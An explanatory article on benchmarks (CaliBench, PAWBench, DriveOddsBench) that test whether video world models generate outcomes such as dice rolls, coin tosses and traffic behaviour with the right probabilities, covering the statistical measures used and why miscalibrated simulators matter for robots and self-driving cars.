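Nobody can check a model's odds at a single blind corner, because a car either comes or doesn't. But a fair die lands on each face one time in six, so a video model that animates the same throw many times should show each face in about a sixth of the videos. Two benchmarks from August 2026 test video models this way. Odyssey, a company that builds world models, made CaliBench. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and several other institutions made PAWBench.

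### Why a realistic video can't reveal the odds

Suppose a model generates 50 videos of a coin toss and the coin lands heads in all of them. Each video may be flawless, with a convincing spin, bounce and shadow, so a reviewer who scores them one at a time would give them all full marks and miss the fault, which shows only across the whole set. Researchers call this concentration on a few outcomes *mode collapse*.

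Scores for physical accuracy don't solve the problem. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) found that the physical understanding of models such as Sora was unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. *RigidBench* found that the models that best predicted an object's motion often scored worst on picture quality. Such tests can catch a ball that falls upwards, but not a coin that always lands heads, because no single video of the coin breaks a law of physics. Comparing each video with one real recording can even reward collapse, as with the model that always imagines the bed on the left.

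Both benchmarks run a video model many times on the same starting image and instruction, changing only the random noise. A multimodal model serves as the readout by examining each video and naming the outcome. A program then counts the outcomes and compares their frequencies with the known odds.

### Total variation distance

The measure of disagreement is the *total variation distance*:

$$\text{TV}(\hat p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left| \hat p_i - q_i \right|$$

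Here *p̂* is the share of videos that end in outcome *i*, and *q* is its true probability. If a coin lands heads in 70% of the videos and tails in 30%, the distance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left( |0.70 - 0.50| + |0.30 - 0.50| \right) = 0.20$$

One video in five would have to end differently for the frequencies to match the known odds. A model that always shows the same result scores 0.50 on a coin and 0.83 on a die.

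The distance also equals the largest error in the probability of any event. It is therefore the quantity *D* in MatterDoor's error formula.

Even a perfect model would usually score above zero, because small samples are uneven by chance. With 32 videos, perfect sampling gives an average distance of about 0.07 for a coin, 0.16 for a die and 0.32 for a lottery with 20 balls. A distance of 0.30 is therefore bad for a coin but normal for the lottery.

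The measure also gives little weight to rare events. In the earlier example, the delivery robot went into the road because its model gave a car a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.02, a distance of only 0.015.

### Nine scenes in CaliBench

*CaliBench* tests six models on nine scenes, with 32 videos for each combination. Two scenes show a ball falling through a Galton board, a triangle of pegs above a row of bins. Three others show a ball reaching a fork, a person reaching a T-junction, and a double pendulum (one rod hanging from another) swinging left or right. The remaining four show a die, a playing card, a lottery machine and a roulette wheel.

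These outcomes look random because they depend on differences too small for any camera to record. For the pendulum, the Odyssey team checked the odds by simulating releases whose angles varied by about half a degree. After three to five seconds, the length of the videos, the lower weight was on the left between 45% and 55% of the time.

The benchmark separates two failures. A video is unreadable if it has no clear outcome, for example because one ball has turned into three. Among the readable videos, the frequencies may still be wrong. The table shows both problems:

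| Model | Die, distance | Ball at a fork, distance | Double pendulum, readable videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.7 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0 of 32 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 2 of 32 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0 of 32 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1 of 32 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 of 32 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 0.28 | 0.06 | 3 of 32 |

In all 32 Veo 3.1 videos, the die landed on the same face. In HappyHorse's videos, the ball went each way 15 times, but its die rolls were nearly as bad as Veo's. No model reliably kept the pendulum in one piece, so its odds remain unknown.

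To test which distances were too large to be chance, the team compared each combination's outcomes with 50,000 sets simulated from the true odds. They used a chi-squared test, which is more sensitive to rare outcomes than the distance is. Of the 54 combinations, 44 had enough readable videos to test. After a correction for multiple tests, 28 of the 44 differed significantly from the true odds, including all six models on the die but only Wan and Veo on the fork.

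The starting image explains part of the error with the die. It shows the faces with one and five dots, and these came up too often. Seedance rolled a one in 56% of its videos and a two in only 3%. When the team added "showing the 2-pip face upward" to the prompt, Seedance rolled a two in three videos out of five, so it could draw that face but rarely did so unprompted. HappyHorse never rolled a two, three, four or six in this experiment, even on request, so it may be unable to. If models have a similar bias on streets, they would favour the visible lamp over the hidden car.

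Sadeghi (2026) warns in *Introducing CaliBench* that engineers who test a robot in a collapsed simulator would miss the rare, dangerous events the simulator was built to find. Models can also generate rare events too often. A roulette ball lands on green 2.7% of the time, but it landed there in about 14% of Wan's readable videos and in 6 of Cosmos's 12.

With 32 videos, the test reliably detects only large errors, so a model can pass without being calibrated. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a model's distance from the known odds must be about 0.24 on the fork, 0.26 on the die and 0.49 on the Galton boards. A model with true odds of 70/30 at the fork would pass at least a third of the time. Seedance narrowly passed after sending the ball one way 22 times and the other way 10 times. When the team repeated the test at a higher resolution, the split was 17 to 14.

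### How guidance strength changes the odds

Engineers can change a diffusion model's odds without retraining it, simply by adjusting the strength of its guidance. In the usual version, the program runs the network twice at each denoising step, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the results:

$$v_\gamma = \gamma \, v_{\text{with prompt}} + (1-\gamma) \, v_{\text{without prompt}}$$

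At a strength *γ* of 1, the program uses only the prompted result. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference between the prompted and unprompted results, which usually gives cleaner pictures that follow the prompt more closely.

Cosmos was the only one of the six models that let the Odyssey team change this setting. They repeated the die test with shorter videos at seven strengths:

| Guidance strength | Readable videos, % | Distance |
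| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 66 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 97 | 0.34 |
| 4.5 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 6.0 (default) | 97 | 0.31 |
| 7.5 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 9.0 | 100 | 0.51 |

At the two lowest strengths, the distance was about what perfect sampling would give with so few readable videos. At 3.0 and above, a six almost never came up. Getting more accurate odds therefore meant losing a fifth to a third of the videos, at least for one model and one die.

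A common approximation shows how guidance can have such a large effect. It treats guidance as raising the prompted probabilities to the power *γ*, dividing by the unprompted ones raised to the power *γ* − 1, and rescaling. Suppose two outcomes have prompted odds of 60/40 and unprompted odds of 50/50. At a strength of 6, the odds become

$$\frac{0.6^6}{0.6^6 + 0.4^6} \approx 0.92$$

or 92/8. Real guided models do not follow this rule exactly, as Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain. They worked out an exact solution for a simplified case, in which the prompted images form several clusters and the unprompted ones form a single broad cloud. Strong guidance moves the clusters apart and also concentrates the samples around one central image, the one that the model would generate from noise set to zero.

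They then tested this prediction on an image generator. For prompts with two almost equally common results, such as an animal facing left or right, they generated 512 images at each guidance strength. As guidance grew stronger, the result that matched the central image became more common, but the other did not vanish, which agrees with their proof that the concentration has a limit.

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that guidance suppresses the less common outcomes early in denoising and reduces the variety within each outcome late in denoising. It recommends applying guidance mainly in the middle. CaliBench varied only the overall strength of guidance, so it doesn't show whether this would make the imagined die rolls match the known odds.

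### Fifty scenes in PAWBench

*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 50 scenes with 50 videos each. Its public dataset gives each scene a starting image, an action such as "Flick the coin once" and a list of possible outcomes. For half of the scenes, the odds are known from the symmetry of a coin or the sizes of the sectors on a spinner. The other half, such as a bowling ball rolling towards seven pins or a dog reaching for a toy, have no known odds.

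For the scenes with known odds, Pu and colleagues report the distance multiplied by 100, so the 70/30 coin would score 20. A scene counts towards a model's average only if at least 20 of its 50 videos are readable. The average over all eleven models was 31.2. To estimate how large a score chance alone would produce, the team replaced every readable outcome with a random draw from the true odds and repeated the calculation 50,000 times. The simulated average was 8.33, and 99% of the simulations gave a value below 9.22.

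For the other scenes, they measured *coverage*, the share of the listed outcomes that appeared at least once. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Distance × 100 | Scenes with enough readable videos, % | Coverage, % | Scenes with enough readable videos, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 20.5 | 80 | 55.2 | 92 |
| MiniMax H3 | 24.2 | 68 | 48.7 | 92 |
| Wan 2.2 | 26.3 | 64 | 63.4 | 92 |
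| LTX-2.3 | 30.1 | 24 | 71.7 | 72 |
| Seedance 2 | 30.5 | 100 | 50.9 | 84 |
| HappyHorse | 43.1 | 92 | 47.1 | 100 |

Of the eleven models, Cosmos matched the known odds best and LTX-2.3 had the best coverage, but each was only middling on the other measure. Even Cosmos's distance from the known odds varied widely, from 3.6 on spinning objects to 35.5 on drawing an item from a collection.

A perfect model might not reach 100% coverage, because an outcome with a true probability of 1% has only about a 40% chance of appearing in 50 videos. Without the true odds, nobody can calculate what coverage to expect from a perfect model. When the team doubled the number of videos for four models, coverage kept rising for three, but the distance barely changed.

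### A tilted pencil and an irrelevant sign

At the corner, the robot has to revise its odds when the reflection brightens and ignore changes unrelated to the cause. Pu and colleagues tested both abilities with pairs of nearly identical scenes.

In one pair, a hand lets go of a pencil that is either upright or already leaning left. The upright pencil should fall left half the time and the leaning one every time. Wan 2.2 showed the upright pencil falling left 16 times and right 33 times, and the leaning pencil falling left 27 times and right 19 times. The share of falls to the left rose from 33% to 59%, so the lean shifted the model's results in the right direction but far too little.

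Another pair differed only in a sign beside a Galton board that suggested where the ball would land. The sign shifted a substantial share of several models' outcomes, even though it couldn't deflect the ball. Irrelevant changes to a coin's appearance and a dispenser's text had similar effects. In the same way, a poster of a car near the blind corner might lead a model to imagine more cars in the side street.

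These tests start over from a changed image, so they don't measure whether a model correctly revises its odds over a series of frames. But a model that barely responds to a visible tilt is unlikely to respond correctly to a faint reflection.

### Naming the outcome in the prompt

If a model can draw every outcome but chooses them in the wrong proportions, another program could do the choosing. Pu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.5 look at each starting image, predict one possible outcome and write a prompt that asked for it. They repeated this for all 50 videos of each scene. In a separate experiment, they wrote the requests themselves and matched them to the true odds, so that 25 of 50 coin prompts asked for heads. The table gives the distance multiplied by 100:

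| Video model | Ordinary prompt | Outcomes chosen by GPT-5.5 | Outcomes matched to the true odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.2 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 15.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 20.5 | 31.6 | 12.8 |
| MiniMax H3 | 24.2 | 38.9 | 10.8 |
| LTX-2.5 | 30.2 | 36.4 | 18.0 |

GPT-5.5 made the odds worse for all four models because its own choices were badly skewed, with a distance of 44.3 before any video was generated. Five multimodal models that described a possible outcome 50 times per scene scored between 34.8 and 42.3. Estimating the odds from a language model's repeated guesses is therefore no better than using the average video model.

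Requesting outcomes in proportion to their true odds helped a lot, but it works only if someone already knows those odds. The video models also produced only 37.6% to 58.1% of the requested outcomes. The frequencies can still look good because errors cancel out. If 10 of 25 requests for heads come out as tails and 10 of 25 requests for tails come out as heads, the total is still 25 of each.

A robot might also use such prompts to compare possible causes. It could generate videos for "a car is approaching" and for "a lamp is faulty", then check which frames look more like the next real one. The prior for each cause would then come from another source, such as traffic counts. The model would have to draw what the prompt describes reliably, because errors that cancel out in a count of coins would not cancel out here. If half the videos for "car" showed no car, the comparison would be of little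 use.

### Noise samples that repel each other

Another remedy leaves the prompt alone and spreads out the starting noise. Jia, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Couple to Control*, draw *k* noise samples *u*, subtract their average *ū* and rescale the results:

$$z_i = \sqrt{\frac{k}{k-1}} \left( u_i - \bar u \right)$$

Each *z* on its own still resembles ordinary noise, but the samples now tend to point away from one another. With two samples, one is exactly the negative of the other.

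The earlier one-number example shows what this does. There, any noise above −0.32 produced a car, which gave the car a probability of about 62.5%. The table shows what happens with two samples:

| Two samples | Both show a car | One shows a car | Neither shows a car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent noise | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Opposite noise | 25% | 75% | 0% |

At least one of the two samples always shows the car, although each still has a 62.5% chance of showing it. Coupling the noise changes how varied a set of samples is, but Jia and colleagues prove that it can't change the odds of any single sample when the prompt and generator are fixed.

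Pu and colleagues tried the method with ten groups of five noise samples. Average coverage rose from 63.4% to 69.2% for Wan 2.2, from 71.7% to 74.8% for LTX-2.3 and from 55.2% to 63.9% for Cosmos. The distances also fell, by about one point for Cosmos and Wan 2.2 and from 30.1 to 19.9 for LTX-2.3. The LTX-2.3 drop is hard to interpret because only six of its scenes had enough readable videos without the method, while eight had enough with it.

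Coupling helps little with the rare events that determine whether the robot should go. An event with a 1% probability has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples with independent noise. No coupling can raise this above 16%, because the chance that at least one sample shows the event can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Changing the odds themselves requires changing the model, which Pu and colleagues also did by retraining Wan 2.2 on different mixtures of outcomes.

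### Misread and unreadable videos

All of these figures depend on a program that reads the outcome of each video. In CaliBench, the program agreed with a person on 152 of 162 videos (93.8%). In PAWBench's study of 1,500 videos, both the program and a group of seven people gave a clear answer on 888, and the program matched the people's most common answer on 722 of those (81.3%). Agreement was 91.7% when at least six of the seven people gave the same answer and 58.7% when only three or four did, so some of the disagreement is about videos that people also find ambiguous.

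Misreadings can't change the distance by more than the share of videos that the program misreads. If that share were 18.7% everywhere and every error made the models look worse, PAWBench's corrected average would be 12.5 instead of 31.2, which is still more than chance would explain. Cosmos's distance would fall from 20.5 to 1.8, so misreadings could in principle account for nearly all of its error, but only if almost every one made the model look worse. Random mistakes would often make a collapsed model look better. If a model's coin always lands heads, its distance is 50, but misreading 18.7% of the videos as tails would lower the measured distance to 31.3.

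Leaving out the unreadable videos is a more serious weakness, because outcomes that are harder for a model to draw will be underrepresented in the readable ones. Only 12 of HappyHorse's 32 playing cards were readable, and those 12 gave a distance of 0.50. Depending on which suits the other 20 would have shown, the distance over all 32 could be from 0 to 0.56. *CaliBench* also calculated each model's error across all scenes with the unreadable videos filled in as favourably as possible, and all six models still had a larger error than chance would explain.

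How a benchmark treats unreadable videos affects which model looks best. CaliBench's overall score counts an unreadable video as completely wrong, and it ranks Seedance first of six models and Cosmos fifth. PAWBench's distance ignores unreadable videos, and it ranks Cosmos first of eleven and Seedance seventh. The two benchmarks also use different scenes, but a robot's designer would have to decide whether an unreadable video is a missing answer or a wrong one. PAWBench's readout is also lenient about how an outcome comes about, so a spinner that ends on blue after an impossible rotation still counts as blue.

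### From dice to streets

Dice and coins are not robot scenes, so a model that handles them badly might still estimate the odds in traffic well. The tested models are general video generators that follow text prompts. A model trained on a robot's own recordings, as DreamerV3 is, could learn more accurately how often things happen in that robot's surroundings. Results also differ so much between a fork and a die that neither predicts the error at a street corner.

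These scenes should still be among the easier ones. Their odds are in textbooks, the whole apparatus is in view, and *CaliBench* notes that even memorizing the statistics of unbiased footage should improve a model's score. Internet footage of dice may be biased, though, since people may prefer to post lucky throws. At the blind corner, the cause is out of sight and the odds vary with the place and time of day.

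Tests closer to a robot's work are still uncommon. Reka's *WorldModelGym* starts from the assumption that imagined and real trajectories have the same distribution under the same actions, which it says people rarely test directly. It measures how much of an agent's real performance remains when the model's predictions replace what the agent perceives. This shows whether errors matter for a task, but not whether the model's odds are right. Researchers can't use symmetry to work out the chance that a car is behind the wall, so they need recordings of many similar moments to test the odds on a street.

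## Testing imagined traffic against recorded drives in DriveOddsBench

Nobody knows the true probability that the car ahead will brake in the next four seconds. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published in November by a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests video models on real traffic without needing that probability. For each of 200 driving recordings, the team gave eleven models the start, had each model generate 16 continuations, and compared these with what the camera recorded next.

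### How Orbis 2 generates the road ahead

Orbis 2, from the University of Freiburg, did best in the benchmark. It takes recent front-camera video and generates the frames that follow. In *Orbis 2*, Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues (2026) argue that most driving models work at a single level of detail, so effort goes into textures that hardly affect where the traffic will be in a few seconds. Orbis 2 therefore compresses each frame into two codes. The detailed code keeps what a decoder needs to redraw the picture. The coarse code has only 16 dimensions and approximates the features of DINO, a pretrained network that captures what is in an image and where.

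The program then generates video in half-second rounds:

1. The coarse predictor reads five coarse codes, spaced half a second apart, and generates the code for half a second ahead.
2. The detail predictor reads the last five frames, a tenth of a second apart, together with the new coarse code, and generates the next five frames.
3. Both predictors move forward by half a second and treat what they have just generated as the past.

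Six seconds of video take twelve rounds. Both predictors use flow matching, so different starting noise leads to different traffic.

Mittal and colleagues trained the two predictors, which together have about 1.07 billion parameters, on 5,890 hours of driving video from four collections. The largest is 2,374 hours of crowd-sourced footage from the United States, Europe and Japan. They later fine-tuned the model on 500 hours of video with recorded vehicle motion so that a user can also specify the car's path.

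General video models learn from a wider mix of data. *GeoSCope* (2026) describes Nvidia's Cosmos 2.5 as trained on 200 million clips of driving, robots and moving people. Two of the general models in the benchmark are from Cosmos 3, the successor to Cosmos 2.5. *Cosmos 3* (2026) lists synthetic datasets of driving, robots and warehouses alongside the model's weights.

### Simulators for testing, and smaller models on the car

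Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a video-generating model called the Waymo World Model as a simulator. Waymo (2026) built it on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and it generates both camera images and laser-scanner data. Engineers can use it to replay a drive with a different decision, or to add a tornado or an elephant to the scene.

The car itself runs a smaller model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains large models and then distils them into compact ones that can work in real time. The onboard model proposes a path, and a separate program checks it. Confusingly, Waymo also uses "world model" for the large model behind all of this, which predicts how other road users will behave. The car forecasts traffic, but Waymo leaves generating camera images to the simulator.

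The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), from the British company Wayve, presents the video model GAIA-2 as a way to simulate common and rare scenes for developing driving systems. Wayve designed the next version, GAIA-3, to evaluate its driving AI, according to James (2025) in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*.

A simulator with the wrong odds can make a driving program look safer than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car ahead brakes hard in 2% of situations and the program crashes in 5% of those, a crash rate of 0.1%. In a simulator where the car ahead brakes hard in only 0.5% of situations, the measured rate would be 0.025%. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using simulation for reinforcement learning as well as for tests, and a program trained where hard braking is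 too rare might learn to follow too closely.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by generating rare events on purpose and weighting the results by how often those events happen on real roads. Automotive World reports that a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles in the United States and that 0.064% of crashes involve a tree. That is about one tree collision per 836 million miles, rare enough to make generating such scenes worthwhile. But crash statistics only correct for how often the scene arises, so how the other cars react once it has begun still depends on the probabilities the model assigns.

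Companies mostly publish claims about realism. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports a "realism score" of 99.7% for the simulator of another company, Waabi. The score measures whether a robotaxi drives the same way in simulation as on the road. A driving program could react identically in both places even if the simulator produced hard braking at a quarter of its real rate. Axios adds that regulators may eventually accept simulated driving tests, but Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds no existing benchmark adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

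### Why one real future is enough

Each recorded moment happened only once. If a model gives a 30% probability that the car ahead will brake, and it does, that probability may have been right, too low or too high. Nobody can rerun that moment 50 more times to see how often the car brakes.

Liu and colleagues get round this with a method that weather forecasters have long used. Take one recording and measure the gap to the car ahead after four seconds, in each of the 16 generated videos and in the real one. This gives 17 numbers. If the model's odds are right, the real gap is simply one more draw from the same distribution, and nothing distinguishes it from the other 16. When the numbers are sorted, the real one is therefore equally likely to be in any of the 17 places:

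$$P(\text{real gap is in place } r) = \frac{1}{17} \quad \text{for } r = 1, \ldots, 17$$

The proof needs only two facts. Exactly one of the 17 numbers occupies each place, so their probabilities of occupying it add up to 1. And because they are interchangeable, those probabilities are all equal. The real gap is the smallest with probability 1/17 and the largest with probability 1/17, so it lies outside the range of all the samples with probability

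$$\frac{2}{17} \approx 11.8\%$$

The expected miss rate doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. The gap may vary by two metres on an open road and by twenty at a busy junction, but a model with the right odds should miss 11.8% of the time in both cases. Results from completely different scenes can therefore be pooled, and the model's miss rate over 200 recordings should be about 11.8%.

Ties and discarded samples could both distort the calculation. Ties occur when a car stands still, or when the tracking program loses the car and repeats its last reading. Always counting a tie as "not smaller" would put the real measurement at the bottom too often, so the team breaks ties at random. Liu and colleagues tried both rules on simulated yes/no outcomes from a perfect model. Random tie-breaking wrongly rejected the model in about 5% of trials, as intended, while strict comparison rejected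 it every time. Discarding strange-looking samples would make the real and imagined videos no longer interchangeable, so the team kept every sample. They dropped a measurement only if at least one video was unreadable, using the same rule for all 17 videos.

### Recordings, measurements and a fixed analysis

The recordings come from Argoverse 2, a public collection of drives in US cities. Each test case has two seconds of front-camera video as input and the next six seconds for comparison. With 16 videos from each of eleven models, the team generated 35,200 futures. They sorted the cases into five types, and one case can belong to several:

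| Situation | Cases | What the program measures | Typical (median) error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving vehicle ahead | 65 | Gap after 4 s | 1.3 m |
| Braking or stopped vehicle ahead | 65 | Gap after 4 s | 1.3 m |
| Vehicle alongside, going the same way | 59 | Sideways offset after 2 s | 0.2 m |
| Oncoming vehicle | 69 | Position after 1 s | 1.4 m |
| Camera car at a junction | 101 | Distance it travels in 4 s | 0.3 m |

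The sorting rules use only what happened before the input ended. If the team had picked cases because the car ahead later braked, even a perfect model would have seemed to predict too little braking.

The program measures a gap by following the vehicle from frame to frame with three trackers and taking the median of their results. It then calculates the distance using the point where the vehicle meets the ground, assuming, like the Porsche headlight detector, that the road is flat. It estimates the camera car's motion from how the picture shifts. The errors in the table come from 60 separate recordings, for which the team could compare the readings with laser-scanner data and the car's logged positions.

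Generated video has small flaws that real video lacks, which could affect the trackers. Liu and colleagues therefore compressed and decompressed the real video with each model's own encoder and decoder before measuring it. They also checked the method by replacing the real video with one of the generated ones. The ranks were then close to uniform for every model, so the method doesn't produce misses by itself.

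The team also fixed the main analysis before measuring any test video, so they could not try many analyses and report the most striking one. They later added a ranking of whole trajectories and a measure called the spread ratio, and they label both additions as exploratory or descriptive.

### The car ahead that brakes

In one test case, the camera car is following a vehicle that brakes. None of the 16 futures from Orbis 2 includes braking, so the real gap after four seconds is smaller than all the imagined ones. In another case, the vehicle ahead slows until it is 10.2 metres away, but the 16 futures from a driving model called Epona put it between 20.7 and 31.9 metres away. A robot that planned with those futures would expect at least twice the real gap.

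Liu and colleagues chose both cases to show the failure, and a single case chosen this way proves little. Even if the model's odds were perfect, the real gap would be the smallest of the 17 in about one case out of 17. Orbis 2 may also give braking some chance, even though none of the 16 samples shows it.

The whole set of recordings is much stronger evidence. The table shows how often the real outcome lay outside all 16 samples, averaged over the situations that the program could measure for each model:

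| Model | Type | Outside all 16, % | Spread ratio | Vehicle ahead placed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orbis 2 | Driving | 28.0 | 0.76 | No clear shift |
| Cosmos3-Nano | General | 29.5 | 0.70 | No clear shift |
| ReWorld-Video | Driving | 30.2 | 0.79 | No clear shift |
| Wan2.1-VACE | General | 40.6 | 0.66 | Too close |
| DrivingWorld | Driving | 42.4 | 0.63 | Too far away |
| Cosmos3-Edge | General | 43.8 | 0.67 | No clear shift |
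| Epona | Driving | 49.5 | 0.57 | Too far away |
| LTX-2.5 | General | 50.2 | 0.50 | No clear shift |
| Vista | Driving | 51.2 | 0.49 | Too close |
| VaViM | Driving | 54.5 | 0.36 | Too close |
| DriveLaW-Video | Driving | 61.2 | 0.42 | No clear shift |

All eleven models have miss rates far above the 11.8% expected of a perfect model, and chance can't plausibly explain any of the differences (adjusted p-values are at most 0.00002). In a typical case with a moving vehicle ahead, four of the eleven models missed the real gap, whereas eleven perfect models would average 1.3 misses.

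VaViM's figure covers only the two situations with a vehicle ahead, because the program couldn't read the others reliably in video that had passed through VaViM's encoder and decoder.

### Samples that lie too close together

The outside rate depends on the number of samples. The models missed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as they should have with two samples per case, but 2.4 to 5.2 times as often as they should have with 16. A company that tested its model with two or three samples could easily overlook the problem.

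The *spread ratio* avoids this. It divides the average distance between two samples, *X* and *X′*, by the average distance between a sample and the real outcome *Y*:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}|X - X'|}{\mathbb{E}|X - Y|}$$

If the real outcome is another draw from the same distribution as the imagined ones, the two averages are equal and the ratio is 1. For example, if four imagined gaps are 20, 22, 24 and 26 metres and the real gap is 17 metres, two imagined gaps differ by 3.33 metres on average and an imagined gap differs from the real one by 6 metres on average, so the ratio is 0.56. A single case can give almost any value, so Liu and colleagues add up the distances over all the cases of one type before dividing. The results range from 0.36 to 0.79 and change by at most 0.01 when the team uses two, four or eight samples instead of 16.

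If a model's samples are centred correctly and both the imagined and real outcomes follow bell curves, the ratio can be converted into a relative width. Orbis 2's ratio of 0.76 would then mean that its imagined outcomes spread only about 0.64 times as widely as the real ones. With 16 samples, a correctly centred model this narrow would miss a little under 30% of the time, close to the 28% measured. Orbis 2's misses also fall on both sides of its samples, which is consistent with samples that are centred correctly but spread too narrowly.

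Measurement errors probably make the models look slightly better here. An independent error of about a metre in every reading spreads out the samples and the real outcomes alike, which moves the ratio towards 1.

### Samples in the wrong place

A model's samples can also miss the real outcome because they are shifted to one side. DriveOddsBench tests for this by converting each rank to a number between 0 and 1 and averaging it over all cases with a moving vehicle ahead. The average should be 0.5. Epona's was about 0.26, so the real gap to the vehicle was usually smaller than most of the imagined ones, which means the model put the vehicle too far ahead. DrivingWorld also put it too far ahead. VaViM, Wan2.1-VACE and Vista put it too close, and VaViM's average was about 0.75.

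Gaps that are too long hide from a robot the risk of hitting the vehicle ahead, while gaps that are too short make it brake needlessly. Although both would produce believable traffic, a simulator built on Epona would probably underestimate rear-end collisions and one built on VaViM would probably overestimate them.

A model whose samples are too narrow needs more varied ones, but adding variety to shifted samples could hide the shift, because a wide enough range eventually includes the real outcome. Shifted samples need a correction to their average instead.

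### Errors in the car's own motion

The largest shifts were in how far the camera car travelled. Cosmos3-Nano, Epona and LTX-2.5 moved it too far, and Vista, Cosmos3-Edge, DriveLaW-Video and DrivingWorld moved it too little. DrivingWorld failed the accuracy check for this measurement, so its result is less certain. Five models missed the real distance in at least 70% of junction cases, including Epona, even though it also receives the car's past positions.

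In those five models, the shift reached its full size within 0.8 seconds, so most of this error comes from having the wrong speed at the start. Vista receives only the last frame, and a single picture doesn't show how fast the car is going. With the right odds for that input, it would generate a wide range of speeds, but its spread ratio over all situations was only 0.49. Cosmos3-Edge has a different problem, a visible jump in 15% of its videos when generation begins. Neither model predicted the car's own path better than a simple forecast that continues at constant speed.

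A robot could avoid some of these errors because it can measure its own speed from its wheels and chooses its next action. The benchmark doesn't give models the car's future actions, so a forecast at a junction includes a prediction of what the human driver will do. But a wrong speed also spoils forecasts involving other vehicles. If a model predicts too high a speed for its own car, the time gap to the vehicle ahead will be too short, even if the model predicts the other vehicle perfectly.

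### A forecast that never looks at the road

A program can pass the rank test while ignoring the camera, by drawing 16 gaps at random from a list of gaps recorded on other drives. The real gap is one more draw from the same general population of gaps, so it is again equally likely to be in any of the 17 places. Weather forecasters call this kind of forecast *climatology*, as when someone predicts tomorrow's temperature from the average for April. At the blind corner, the equivalent model would always give a car the same probability, whether or not the ground was getting brighter.

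To catch this, Liu and colleagues add a second score, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which uses the same two distances as the spread ratio:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - Y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

A lower score is better. For the four imagined gaps above, the score is 6 − 3.33/2 = 4.33 metres. The first term penalizes samples far from the real outcome. The second lowers the score when the samples vary; without it, a model would do best by always generating the median. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

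Averaged over many scenes, the score splits into parts. Climatology scores *U* + *I*, where *U* is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true odds in each scene, and *I* is what the scene reveals about the outcome. A model scores *U* + *D*, where *D* measures how far its odds are from the true ones. The share of climatology's error that the model removes is therefore

$$1 - \frac{U + D}{U + I} = \frac{I - D}{U + I}$$

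In an invented example where *U* is 1 metre, *I* is 1.5 and *D* is 0.5, climatology scores 2.5 and the model scores 1.5, so the model removes 40% of climatology's error. A model with the true odds would remove 60%. A forecast with the wrong odds can therefore still be useful, as long as *D* is smaller than *I*.

Nine of the eleven models forecast better than climatology, which uses the recorded gaps and positions from other drives. Orbis 2 reduced climatology's error by 56%, Cosmos3-Nano by 45% and ReWorld-Video by 37%, while Cosmos3-Edge had the smallest reduction, at 6%. Vista and VaViM were worse than climatology, by 17% and 30%, even though their forecasts used 16 generated videos of the actual street.

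The team approximated climatology with the separate recordings they had used to check the measuring program. Some situations have only about 20 of these recordings, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

### Neither size nor specialization explains the ranking

Liu and colleagues combined readability, outside rates, shift and the improvement on climatology into a summary score. Neither driving models nor larger models scored consistently higher. Driving models came first and third but also took the last three places. Orbis 2, with about 1 billion parameters, beat Cosmos3-Nano with 16 billion and LTX-2.5 with 22 billion. ReWorld-Video and DriveLaW-Video each have 2 billion parameters and receive the same last second of video, yet they came third and ninth. Eleven models are too few to rule out a modest effect of size or type, but any such effect is clearly smaller than the differences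 between individual designs.

Sampling settings may explain part of the differences. The team ran nearly every model with its developers' recommended settings. For both Cosmos models, that meant a guidance strength of 6, the setting at which Cosmos 3 Super's die rolls were clearly skewed in CaliBench. DrivingWorld chooses each piece of the picture from its 30 most probable codes, which removes rare possibilities. VaViM by default always takes the most probable code, which would have produced 16 identical videos, so the team switched it to ordinary random sampling.

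Guidance can't fully explain the differences in outside rates, though. Orbis 2, Epona and LTX-2.5 use no guidance, and their outside rates range from 28% to 50%. The two Cosmos models have identical settings, but their rates still differ by 14 percentage points. The benchmark measures each model together with its settings and doesn't test whether other settings would have brought the odds closer to reality.

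### Passing would not prove calibration

The test covers only a few measured quantities, so two futures can have the same gap after four seconds even if the vehicle ahead braked and sped up again in only one of them. To catch some of these differences, Liu and colleagues also ranked all 17 trajectories as wholes by how central they were. The real one was the least central in 17% to 52% of cases, compared with the expected 5.9%.

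A model with perfect ranks could still be wrong, because opposite errors can cancel out. For example, a model that put vehicles too far ahead on fast roads and too close in slow traffic might pass when the two are pooled. Splitting the cases by situation helps a little, but with about 65 cases in a group, the test detects only average shifts of about 0.10 or more on the scale from 0 to 1.

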